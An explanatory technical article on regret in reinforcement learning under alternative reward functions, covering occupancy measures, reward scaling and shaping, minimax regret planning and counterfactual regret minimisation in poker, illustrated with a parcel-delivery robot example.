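# Regret and Alternative Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

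## What it means to score behaviour under a different reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, makes a long series of decisions and receives a number after each one. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that makes their total large. Regret is the total that the best possible behaviour would earn minus the total that the agent's behaviour earns. People usually calculate regret with the reward function they used in training. They can also calculate it for the same behaviour with a different reward function, even if the agent never received any reward from that function.

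The reward function in the training code is rarely exactly what its designers want, so there is usually another one worth considering. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, attributed this partly to the difficulty of putting precise numbers on preferences, and partly to how easily people confuse a situation that is good in itself with one from which good situations are easy to reach. Learning the reward from people's choices does not fully solve the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

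### Rewards as prices, behaviour as quantities

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state *s* (a robot's position and what it is carrying, for example) and takes an action *a*. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. The agent follows a policy π, which gives an action for every state, or a probability for every action in that state. The reward function *r* assigns a number *r*(*s*, *a*) to each state-action pair.

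What training tries to raise is the return, which covers the whole run and not just one step:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The value of a policy π is the expected sum of rewards when the agent follows π, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it favours earning rewards sooner. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends at each step.

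The same sum can be computed by grouping the steps by state and action instead of adding rewards in order of time. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with a visit at step *t* counted as γᵗ. These numbers are the policy's visitation frequencies, or its occupancy measure. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state and repeats one action forever has a frequency of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that pair and 0 for every other pair. The frequencies of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes one action in one state at every step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) rescales the frequencies by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1.

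The return is then each reward times its frequency, summed over all pairs:

J_r(π) = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a) = r·f

The calculation works like a shopping bill, with *f* as the quantities and *r* as the prices. Someone who keeps the list of quantities can work out what the same basket would cost at another shop. Similarly, anyone who knows a policy's frequencies can multiply them by the new rewards and add up the results to get the new return, without running the agent again. This only works if the records cover whatever the new reward depends on, so a firm that counted parcels but not breakages cannot later penalise breakages.

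A policy's return depends on its behaviour only through the frequencies *f*, so two policies with the same frequencies earn the same return under every reward function. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) adds that the distance between two policies' frequencies equals the largest difference in return that any reward function within a fixed size limit can produce. Policies that behave almost identically therefore earn similar returns under any reward function of moderate size.

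Not every list of quantities is possible. An agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there from somewhere, so the frequencies have to balance. For each state *s′*,

Σₐ f(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a)

where μ gives the starting probabilities, P gives the transition probabilities, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (*s*, *a*). Any non-negative *f* that satisfies the balance belongs to some policy. To recover the policy at a state the agent visits, divide each action's frequency by the total for that state. So finding the best policy for *r* means maximising r·f subject to linear constraints, which is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with well-known methods of solution.

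### Regret under a reward

With *g* standing for any achievable list of frequencies, the regret of a policy π under a reward *r* is

max over g of (r·g) − r·f

which is the form in which Regan and Boutilier define it. It is zero when no policy does better than π under *r*, and positive otherwise.

Both terms in the regret use the same reward *r*. This matters because every policy will have a low return under some rewards. If the task is to keep a house intact during an earthquake, for example, we learn little about a policy from its low return. Regret accounts for this difficulty because a policy has positive regret under *r* only if some other policy would have earned a higher return under *r*.

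Suppose a robot carries parcels through a house full of vases and has only three possible policies. Fast makes 10 deliveries in a shift and breaks 4 vases. Careful makes 7 deliveries and breaks 1. Idle stays in its dock, so it delivers nothing and breaks nothing. These counts are already discounted. Reward A gives 1 point per delivery. Reward B does the same but subtracts 3 points for each broken vase, so Fast's return under B is 10 − 12 = −2.

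| Policy | Deliveries | Vases broken | Return under A | Return under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Careful | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Idle shows that regret can differ between two rewards even when return does not. Its return is 0 under both rewards, but its regret is 10 under A and 4 under B because the best possible return is higher under A. Fast has zero regret under A but is the worst of the three under B, behind even Idle.

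Under any one reward, a blend of policies never does better than the best policy in it, because return is linear in the frequencies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each shift and goes Fast on heads and Careful on tails. Its expected counts are 8.5 deliveries and 2.5 vases, which gives returns of 8.5 and 1 under the two rewards and regrets of 1.5 and 3, exactly halfway between the Fast and Careful rows. Regret should therefore be measured against the best row in the table.

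The loss from optimising the wrong reward depends on which reward is the true one. Fast, the best policy for A, scores 6 less than Careful under B, while Careful, the best policy for B, scores only 3 less than Fast under A. Fast makes three more deliveries than Careful but also breaks three more vases. Only the deliveries count under A, so the difference is 3. Under B, the extra broken vases subtract 9 and the extra deliveries add 3, which leaves Fast 6 behind.

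In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) use a notation that distinguishes the two directions: SubOpt(r, r̂) is the loss under *r* of the policy that is best for r̂. Here, SubOpt(B, A) = 6 and SubOpt(A, B) = 3. They also prove an upper bound on this loss, which is the largest error in the reward multiplied by the total difference in visits between the two best policies. For the robot the bound is 3 × 6 = 18, which is too far above either real loss to be much use as an estimate. It does imply that a mistaken reward causes no loss if the best policy for it goes to the same places and does the same things as the best policy for the true reward.

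### Rescoring, regret and retraining

The question "what if the reward had been B?" could mean several things when asked about the Fast robot, and some of them take much more work to answer than others.

Fast scores −2 under B. Calculating this score from Fast's recorded behaviour is called rescoring.

They may instead want to know how far Fast falls short of the best possible return under B. This shortfall is the regret, 6. The robot's logs are not enough to calculate it because they record only fast trips and don't show that a careful trip exists or that it would earn 4. Finding the best possible return, which is the first term of the regret, requires solving the planning problem for B. That takes either a model of the environment or data broad enough to stand in for one.

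Scoring behaviour under a new reward does not have to require new data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how to collect one dataset that can be used for every reward. For each state and time step, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that time. An ordinary learning method then finds policies that get there, and on arrival the agent acts at random. The algorithm collects its dataset by sampling from all of these policies. One can then optimise any number of later reward functions using computation alone, even if the choice of each new reward depends on the results of earlier ones.

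A more recent approach also tries to do most of the computation in advance. Tu and colleagues work with behavioural foundation models, which learn a whole family of policies before anyone specifies a reward. Given a reward, the model approximates it using features it has already learned and selects the matching policy without further training. The selected policy is often not the best one. On one maze task, Tu and colleagues raised the success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% by changing how the model translates the reward into its features, without changing the learned policies. If regret is measured against a policy that is worse than the true optimum, the result is too small, and a policy can appear optimal when a better one exists.

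The remaining reading of the question concerns the agent rather than the policy. It is about what the agent would have done if its designers had trained it on B, which only a new training run with the same learning method can show. That run might not produce Careful. Suppose a beginner under B breaks vases on nearly every early trip, loses 3 points each time, and settles into staying in the dock. Retraining then produces Idle, with a return of 0. This improves the score under B by 2 points, from −2 to 0, although the regret of Fast was 6. Regret is the most that retraining could have gained, and the actual gain depends on the learner.

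Designers often test a learned reward function with training runs of this kind, training an agent on the learned reward and scoring the result under the true one. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) objected that this test takes a lot of computation and confuses two kinds of fault. If the agent does badly, the reward may be wrong, or the optimiser may have failed to find a good policy for a reward that was fine. The Idle robot is an example of the second fault, since it ends up in its dock even though nothing is wrong with Reward B.

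### Why the two returns cannot be subtracted

Fast earns 10 under A and −2 under B. In general, the difference J_B(π) − J_A(π), here −12, has no meaning, so we can't say that Fast loses 12 when the reward changes.

Adding a flat bonus of 100 points per shift to reward B changes the returns to 98 for Fast, 104 for Careful and 100 for Idle. The differences between policies stay the same, so the regrets are still 6, 0 and 4, but Fast now seems to gain 88 from the change of reward. Multiplying the original B by 10 also preserves every preference, but it turns the apparent loss of 12 into a loss of 30. Subtracting returns under different rewards is like subtracting a temperature in Celsius from one in Fahrenheit. The 12 looked sensible only because both rewards happened to give 1 point for a delivery and 0 for an empty shift, which reward functions don't have to do.

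In utility theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's choices between gambles fix a utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues carried this result over to rewards. Even if we know exactly someone's preferences over every possible gamble on the agent's behaviour, those preferences don't determine the scale of the return or its zero point.

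The constant can also hide inside the reward in a less obvious way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function Φ of the state, a "potential", and whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over a run the additions cancel in pairs: the γΦ(s₁) from the first step meets a −γΦ(s₁) from the discounted second step, and so on down the line. All that survives is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. Every policy's return moves by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The designer can make that amount anything at all by choosing Φ at the starting state. Two reward functions can therefore agree about every pair of policies while the returns they assign to one policy lie a million points apart.

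Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change besides positive scaling and this kind of shaping may alter which policy is best. When the environment is fixed, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the average reward for that action stays the same. According to a theorem that Skalse and colleagues use in *STARC*, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and this redistribution turns one into the other.

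The bonus of 100 was added once per shift, but designers more often add a constant to the reward at each step. This is sure to preserve the ranking of policies only if they all run for the same length of time. Every return then rises by the same amount, which is c/(1 − γ) for a constant *c* in an endless task. If runs can end, a policy that lasts longer collects the constant more often. For example, if Fast finishes its shift in 20 steps and Careful in 30, adding 1 point per step to reward A raises their undiscounted returns from 10 and 7 to 30 and 37, which puts Careful ahead. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, show that subtracting enough from each step makes it best to finish as soon as possible, while adding enough makes it best to avoid finishing. Their remedy is to treat the end of a run as a state that goes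 on forever with zero reward, and to shift the rewards there too, so that the constant again changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Regret removes the constant, which appears in both terms and cancels, but it does not remove the scale. Multiplying B by 10 changes the regrets to 60, 0 and 40. Comparing the 6 and the 3 in the robot's asymmetry therefore needs care, because the 6 is in points of B and the 3 is in points of A. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the reward's range, which is the best return any policy can achieve minus the worst. For the three robot policies, the range is 10 under A and 6 under B. Careful's loss under A becomes 3/10 and Fast's loss under B becomes 6/6, the largest possible, so the asymmetry grows. Kim and colleagues instead consider only reward functions whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1.

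Calculating "regret over a set of rewards" means comparing policies under one reward at a time, without subtracting across rewards. A decision rule like minimax regret, which looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, then compares these regrets with each other, so the scale of each reward can affect the result. Halving all the numbers in B, for example, reduces Fast's regret from 6 to 3. Anyone who uses such a rule assumes, knowingly or not, how many points of one reward are worth a point of another.

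### A quantity without a settled name

The literature has no single standard quantity called "counterfactual regret" with respect to the reward, meaning a loss measured by a reward the agent never had. Counterfactual regret is an established term in game theory, where the payoffs stay fixed and only the player's action varies. *ESCHER* (2022), a paper on learning in games, defines it as the regret for not switching to a particular action at a particular decision point, and Murphy's survey also lists it among the algorithms for games.

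Other work uses "counterfactual" differently in connection with rewards. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), a "counterfactual agent" is one whose reward depends on what a parent would say if asked, whether or not the agent asks. The paper compares it with a standard agent that avoids asking to keep a high-reward option open. The standard agent earns 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the correct reward, compared with 0.9 for the counterfactual agent. This is a rescoring of the kind described above, but "counterfactual" refers to how the agent learns its reward, not to the loss. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) keeps the reward fixed and changes the behaviour, using alternative courses of action to explain a learned reward function.

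Regan and Boutilier call this quantity regret, while Kim and colleagues and Tu and colleagues call it the suboptimality gap. Murphy describes regret as a difference from a reference policy, which need not be the best one, and *STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, refers to the regret of using one policy instead of another. The choice of reference policy can change the result. With Idle as the reference, Fast's regret under B is 2 instead of 6, and Careful's is −4.

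## Regret over actions, from decision theory to games (1951 onward)

Regret was first used in a rule for choosing an action when the probabilities are unknown. The statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage introduced this rule, the minimax regret criterion, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). It uses a table of payoffs with a row for each action and a column for each state the world might be in, as far as the chooser knows. An action's regret in a column is the best payoff in that column minus the action's payoff. The criterion picks the action whose largest regret across the columns is smallest.

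Suppose the owner of the parcel robot has settled on reward B (1 point per delivery, minus 3 per broken vase) but doesn't know whether the vases are still in the house. If they are in storage, Fast earns 10, Careful 7 and Idle 0. If they are in the house, the three earn −2, 4 and 0. These are the same returns as under rewards A and B, but now both sets come from one reward function, and the owner is uncertain only about where the vases are. The largest regrets are 6 for Fast, 3 for Careful and 10 for Idle, so the criterion picks Careful.

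Maximin value, a more cautious rule, picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. It also picks Careful here, but it disagrees with minimax regret if Careful is unavailable. Maximin then picks Idle, which keeps the robot in its dock, because Idle's worst payoff is 0 and Fast's is −2. Minimax regret picks Fast, because Fast's worst regret is only 2, compared with 10 for Idle.

An awkward property of minimax regret is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the owner, who so far has only Fast and Idle, gets a third policy that earns 12 if the vases are in the house and loses 20 if they are not. The criterion rejects this policy because its worst regret is 30. But the policy raises the best payoff when the vases are in the house to 12, which makes the worst regret 14 for Fast and 12 for Idle, so the criterion now selects Idle instead of Fast.

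Savage later lost faith in rules of this kind. In the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he put minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics and argued for personal probabilities instead. With probabilities, the action with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected payoff, because the best payoff in a column doesn't depend on what the chooser does. If the vases are in the house with probability *p*, Fast has an expected regret of 6*p* and Careful one of 3(1 − *p*), so Fast is better when *p* is below 1/3. Their expected payoffs, 10 − 12*p* and 7 − 3*p*, are also equal at *p* = 1/3.

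### The best fixed choice in hindsight

Regret has had a longer career in problems where someone makes the same kind of decision many times and can learn from the results. Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, define it as the payoff lost by playing the strategies one actually played instead of the best single strategy in hindsight. If *u*ₜ(*a*) is the payoff of action *a* in round *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action the learner took, the regret after *T* rounds is

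max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

*Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) uses a coin game as a test. The learner tries to match an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the remaining 60%, and wins or loses one point each round. The learner is judged against the best fixed choice, always showing tails, which earns an average of 0.2 points per round. Switching from heads to tails at the right moment would earn one point per round, but the standard excludes this because it is not a fixed choice.

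The learner is compared only with fixed choices because a stricter standard would be out of reach. An adversary who knows the learner's probabilities can, in every round, give 1 point to the less likely of two actions and 0 to the other. Whatever its method, the learner can then expect at most half a point per round, while picking the better action each time would earn a full point. However, some methods have regret against the best fixed action that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. One of them, regret matching, has a regret of at most about 141 points after 10,000 rounds of this game, or 0.014 per round.

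The adversary changes the rewards in every round, so this might look like regret over rewards. It is still regret over actions, because in each round the learner and the fixed alternative face the same payoffs. If each round is a full episode in the same environment, with reward *r*ₜ and visitation frequencies *f*ₜ, the regret is

max over g of Σₜ rₜ·(g − fₜ)

The same list of frequencies *g* must be used in every round, so the best list is that of the policy that is optimal for the sum of all the rewards. Both sides of the comparison use the same sequence of rewards and differ only in the policy.

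Hindsight regret also holds the opponent's moves fixed when it compares the learner's choices with alternatives. It ignores that a real opponent might have answered a long run of tails by showing heads.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation, step by step

In a game like poker, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the game, so calculating a regret for each one is infeasible. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that breaks the problem into a separate regret at each decision point.

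The decision points are information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. For example, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player holds the queen and checks, which means passing without betting. The second player bets one chip, and the first must call or fold. The second player may hold the jack or the king, so this information set contains two positions, and the first player must call with the same probability in both.

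Next comes the counterfactual value of each action. For every position *h* in the information set *I*, the algorithm multiplies the player's expected payoff after taking the action by π₋ᵢ(*h*), the probability that chance and the other players' moves lead to *h*:

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × (expected payoff after taking a at h)

There are six equally likely deals. If the opponent currently bets with any card, each of the two positions has a weight of 1/6. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its value is 0. Folding loses the first chip in both positions, so its value is −1/3. If the player currently calls half the time, the value of that strategy is −1/6. The regret for an action is its value minus the value of the current strategy, which gives 1/6 for calling and −1/6 for folding.

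The weight leaves out the first player's own probability of checking with a queen. Zinkevich and colleagues describe the weight as the probability of reaching the information set "if the player had tried to do so". If it included the player's own choices, a player who never checked with a queen would have zero regret for whatever they planned to do afterwards. They could keep a bad plan indefinitely, and keep avoiding the check because the plan made it look bad.

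The algorithm then adds up each action's regrets over all the rounds so far and sets the next strategy by regret matching, which treats negative totals as zero and gives each action a probability proportional to its total. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability. Two copies of the algorithm play each other, and in each round they recalculate the values and update the totals at every information set.

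What makes this work is a theorem that links the local regrets to the regret of the whole strategy:

total regret ≤ Σ over information sets of the largest positive regret there

To see why, take any fixed plan that would have done better than what the player did. Its advantage splits into gains from choosing differently at particular information sets, each multiplied by the probability that the plan leads the player there. That probability is at most 1, so no gain can exceed the largest positive regret at its information set. Pushing every local regret towards zero therefore pushes the total regret towards zero as well. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the average regret per round is at most

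Δ |I| √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |*I*| the number of the player's information sets, |*A*| the largest number of actions at any of them, and *T* the number of rounds. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The theorem assumes that players never forget what they knew or the order in which they learned it. Lanctot and colleagues point out that without this assumption, regret matching still works at each information set, but the local regrets may no longer bound the total regret. Their paper restores the guarantee for some games with forgetting. In one, a form of poker with dice, the players forget their first roll and remember only the sum of their two rolls. Forgetting the first roll reduces the memory the algorithm needs and loses nothing that matters, because only the sum decides who wins.

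In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε, and let *v* be the first player's average payoff. No strategy earns the first player more than *v* + ε against the second player's average strategy, and the first player's average strategy earns at least *v* − ε against any strategy. When the two average strategies are played against each other, the first player's payoff is between these limits, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching, which makes the pair a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The guarantee covers only the average strategies, and the strategies played in individual rounds may keep cycling. With more than two players, low regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

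The algorithm can learn slowly when one action is far worse than the others. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round, the algorithm picks each with equal probability and averages about −333,333, so the first two actions end the round with regrets of about 333,333 that differ by only 1. The algorithm needs 471,407 rounds to settle entirely on the better one, but only 970 if round *t* counts *t* times as much as the first round.

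### What the algorithm did for poker

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and almost 10¹⁸ game states. They simplified the game by sorting similar hands into ten groups in each of the four betting rounds. This left about 1.65 × 10¹² states, roughly a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. CFR ran for two billion iterations of self-play, which took less than 14 days on four processors. The best possible opponent in the simplified game could then win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. An opponent in the full game, who could distinguish between the grouped hands, might have won more.

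In 2015 a faster variant, CFR+, essentially solved the full limit game. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) reports that this took nearly 8 million core hours and involved 262 tebibytes of data, compressed to 10.9. Libratus and DeepStack, two programs that beat professionals at the no-limit game, also used methods from the same family.

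In all this work, only the player's own moves are counterfactual, and a won pot is worth the same in the actual and the imagined hand. Morrill extended CFR to Markov decision processes with uncertain reward functions to train cautious agents, but that work makes the reward uncertainty part of the game, and the regrets are still for the agent's actions.

### What would have happened in this episode

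CFR uses the rules of the game and both players' strategies to calculate what any action would earn on average over the hidden cards. It doesn't need to determine what would have happened in one particular hand. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), Rawat separates these two meanings of "counterfactual", distinguishing the results of using a different policy in general from those of taking a different action in an episode that has already taken place.

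The second is much harder to answer outside a game, because every real episode includes luck that nobody recorded. Suppose a boat heads east and an unseen current pushes it off course. To work out where it would have ended up if it had headed north, we have to keep the same current and change only the heading. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model, a program that predicts the results of actions, cannot learn to do this from records of actual transitions alone, no matter how large the model is or how much data it has.

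Records of single actions show what each action produced, but not what another action would have produced from the same random draw. Let *U* be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In one world, both actions produce *U*. In another, the first action produces *U* and the second produces 1 − *U*. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, so records of single actions cannot distinguish the two worlds. Yet if the first action has just produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

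Something else has to supply the link, and the paper uses an assumption from physics. If the action and the disturbance push on the system as separate forces, then over a short time their effects roughly add. The alternative outcome is then approximately

observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will move 10 metres east if it heads east and 10 metres north if it heads north. The boat heads east and ends up 12 metres east and 1 metre south. The current must have added 2 metres east and 1 metre south, so if the boat had headed north, it would have finished about 2 metres east and 9 metres north.

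The main experiments used simulators, where the researchers could replay an event from the same state with the same disturbance but a different action. They trained the world models on images from about 8,000 ordinary episodes per environment and used the replays only for testing. In four environments, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup toy, the uncorrected world models explained 38–46% of the variance in the true alternative outcomes. The correction raised this to 86–96%. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the observed outcome explained only about 50%, so most of the improvement came from what the observed outcome revealed about the disturbance. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the method needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

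In another test, the models had to find, after the event, the action that would have reached a goal. The corrected models succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner given the simulator but not the outcome. A planner given both the simulator and the disturbance succeeded every time.

The correction fails when the effects don't add. For example, when a worn motor delivers only part of each command, the size of the disturbance depends on the action. In the robot-hand version of this fault, the ordinary model explained 41–42% of the variance and the corrected one at most 11%. Collisions cause a similar problem. The correction does even worse in the *U* and 1 − *U* example, where its squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed outcome. Ordinary records can reveal some of these cases but can never show that the correction is safe. Showing that requires a simulator,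 repeated trials under the same disturbance, or knowledge of how the disturbance enters the system.

Training a policy requires a less accurate causal model than explaining a single event does. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) generate alternative versions of an episode with the same luck and subtract their average return from the actual one, which makes it easier to separate the effect of actions from luck. They prove that the resulting updates are correct on average for any causal model that matches the environment's transition probabilities, even if it links actions and luck wrongly. A wrong link can only make the updates noisier. In a game where a dinosaur must avoid random obstacles, agents trained with such a model hit 3.8% of the obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with an ordinary world model. Results across the fifteen runs varied by ±1.2 points with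 the causal model and ±14.1 with the ordinary one, so much of the gain may come from avoiding a few very bad runs.

Rescoring the boat's recorded trip under a new reward needs no world model, because the action and the path stay the same. Regret under the new reward also depends on other policies, but it is an average over disturbances. Ordinary records can be enough to estimate that average if they cover the alternative actions and if no unrecorded factor influenced which actions were chosen. The disturbance has to be held fixed only when judging a single episode, such as whether Careful would also have broken the vase that Fast broke on Tuesday.

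## Planning when the reward is only partly known (2009 onward)

In Savage's table, the chooser knows the payoffs but is unsure about the state of the world. Regan and Boutilier, in work they first presented in 2009, moved the uncertainty to the payoffs. Their planner has a model of how the environment behaves but only partial information about the reward: bounds given by a user, answers to earlier questions, or the behaviour of someone pursuing the same goal. The reward functions that fit this information form the feasible reward set, ℛ.

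Their rule starts from R(*f*, *r*), the regret under the reward *r* of the policy with visitation frequencies *f*, and takes two further steps:

MR(f) = max over r in ℛ of R(f, r)

MMR = min over f of MR(f)

MR(*f*) is the maximum regret of *f*. One can picture an adversary who sees the planner's policy *f* and chooses the feasible reward under which it falls furthest short of *g*, the best policy for that reward. MMR is the minimax regret, the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. If a policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy's expected return can be more than δ higher, whichever reward in ℛ is the true one, and this guarantee doesn't require assigning probabilities to the rewards.

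### The robot with an unknown vase penalty

Suppose we know that the parcel robot's owner gives 1 point per delivery and subtracts between 0 and 3 points for each broken vase. To find a policy's lowest return and highest regret, we only need to check rewards A and B from the delivery table, which are the two ends of this range. A policy's return changes linearly with the penalty, so it is lowest at one end. Its regret is the largest amount by which any policy's return exceeds its own. Each of these differences is also linear in the penalty, so the regret is highest at one end.

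Careful is the maximin choice, and its worst return is 4, which occurs under B. Mixing in some Fast shifts would lower that return.

The policy that minimises the maximum regret is a blend of Fast and Careful. If the robot goes Fast with probability *p* and Careful otherwise, its regret is 3(1 − *p*) under A and 6*p* under B. The larger of the two is smallest at *p* = 1/3, where both equal 2. When the owner had to pick a single row of the table, Savage's criterion gave Careful, with a worst regret of 3. Regan and Boutilier instead optimise over frequencies, which include every blend.

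The regret of 2 is an average over the coin toss. If B is the true reward, the robot still loses 6 on every shift it goes Fast. Random choices can also be hard to defend. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) asks how one would explain them to practitioners when the decision is a patient's treatment.

In larger problems, maximin can discard information about the reward. Suppose each state-action pair has its own lower and upper bound on the reward. Frequencies are never negative, so the worst case for every policy is the reward function with all its entries at their lower bounds. Maximin then reduces to ordinary planning for that reward function and ignores the upper bounds. Under minimax regret, the adversary sets rewards to their upper bounds where *g* collects them more often than *f*, and to their lower bounds where *f* collects them more often. Ignoring an option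 that might be excellent can therefore increase the planner's maximum regret.

### Why the problem does not split by time step

Ordinary planning methods work backwards, finding the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This doesn't work for regret because the adversary has to choose one reward for the whole run.

If the robot uses Fast for a morning shift and Careful for an afternoon shift, its regret is 0 + 3 = 3 under A and 6 + 0 = 6 under B, so its worst regret is 6. A method that handled each shift separately would let the adversary choose B in the morning and A in the afternoon, for a total of 9. The regret could only be that high if the owner cared about vases in the morning but not in the afternoon.

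Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a compromise for problems where both the rewards and the environment are uncertain: the adversary may change its choice only every *n* steps. The resulting bound still overstates the worst regret, but multiplying *n* by a whole number never makes the best achievable bound worse. In simulated medical, rescue and underwater navigation tasks, larger values of *n* gave lower regret but took more computing time. Rigter and colleagues also claim that *n* = 1 is exact when the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others. This is doubtful, because Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that with uncertain transitions the problem is NP-hard even under this independence,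 so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

Regan and Boutilier instead write the whole problem in terms of frequencies:

minimise δ, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every reward r in ℛ and every policy g

The problem has infinitely many constraints, but only a few affect the answer. Their method finds these few by alternating between two calculations. The master problem finds the best *f* under the constraints collected so far. The subproblem then lets the adversary choose freely and adds the constraint that *f* violates most.

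In the robot example, the method starts with Fast and no constraints. The subproblem finds a regret of 6, with the adversary choosing reward B and the policy Careful. After this constraint is added, the master problem switches to Careful and calculates a worst regret of 0. The subproblem then finds a regret of 3, with the adversary choosing A and Fast. With both constraints, the master problem returns the blend with *p* = 1/3 and a worst regret of 2. The subproblem also finds a maximum regret of 2, so the method stops.

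The master problem is about as easy as ordinary planning, and the subproblem takes nearly all the computing time. In the subproblem, the adversary chooses *r* and *g* together. The objective multiplies them, so it is non-convex, and a search can get stuck at a choice that is only locally the worst. Regan and Boutilier turn the subproblem into a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, which they could solve exactly only for small problems. Allowing the variables to be fractions makes the calculation much faster, and on random problems the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. However, this approximation can underestimate the worst regret, though it cannot overestimate it.

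Maximin avoids this difficulty because its adversary chooses only the reward. Grand-Clément shows that the maximin problem becomes a single linear program when linear constraints define ℛ. Minimax regret is just as easy if ℛ is a short list of rewards, because one can compute the best return under each reward beforehand, which leaves one constraint per reward.

### How much a point is worth

Minimax regret compares points of A with points of B, so the blend that minimizes the maximum regret depends on the scale of each reward. If we multiply B by 10, the two regrets are equal when 60*p* = 3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/21. The robot now goes Fast on one shift in 21 instead of one in three, even though the owner's possible wishes haven't changed.

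Maximin is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If B is multiplied by 10, maximin no longer picks Careful every time but picks Fast with probability 11/21, because Careful's worst case is now its return of 7 under A. Unlike regret, maximin also depends on constants added to a reward function. Adding 100 points per shift to B leaves every regret unchanged, but it makes maximin pick Fast every time because B is no longer the worst case for any policy.

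An obvious reply is to normalise, putting every reward on a standard scale before comparing regrets. There are several reasonable ways to do it:

| How the rewards are scaled | Careful's regret under A | Fast's regret under B | Probability of Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| B multiplied by 10 | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Best return minus worst return set to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 23% |
| Idle's return set to 0, best return set to 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 17% |
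| Weights on deliveries and vases scaled to length 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 61% |

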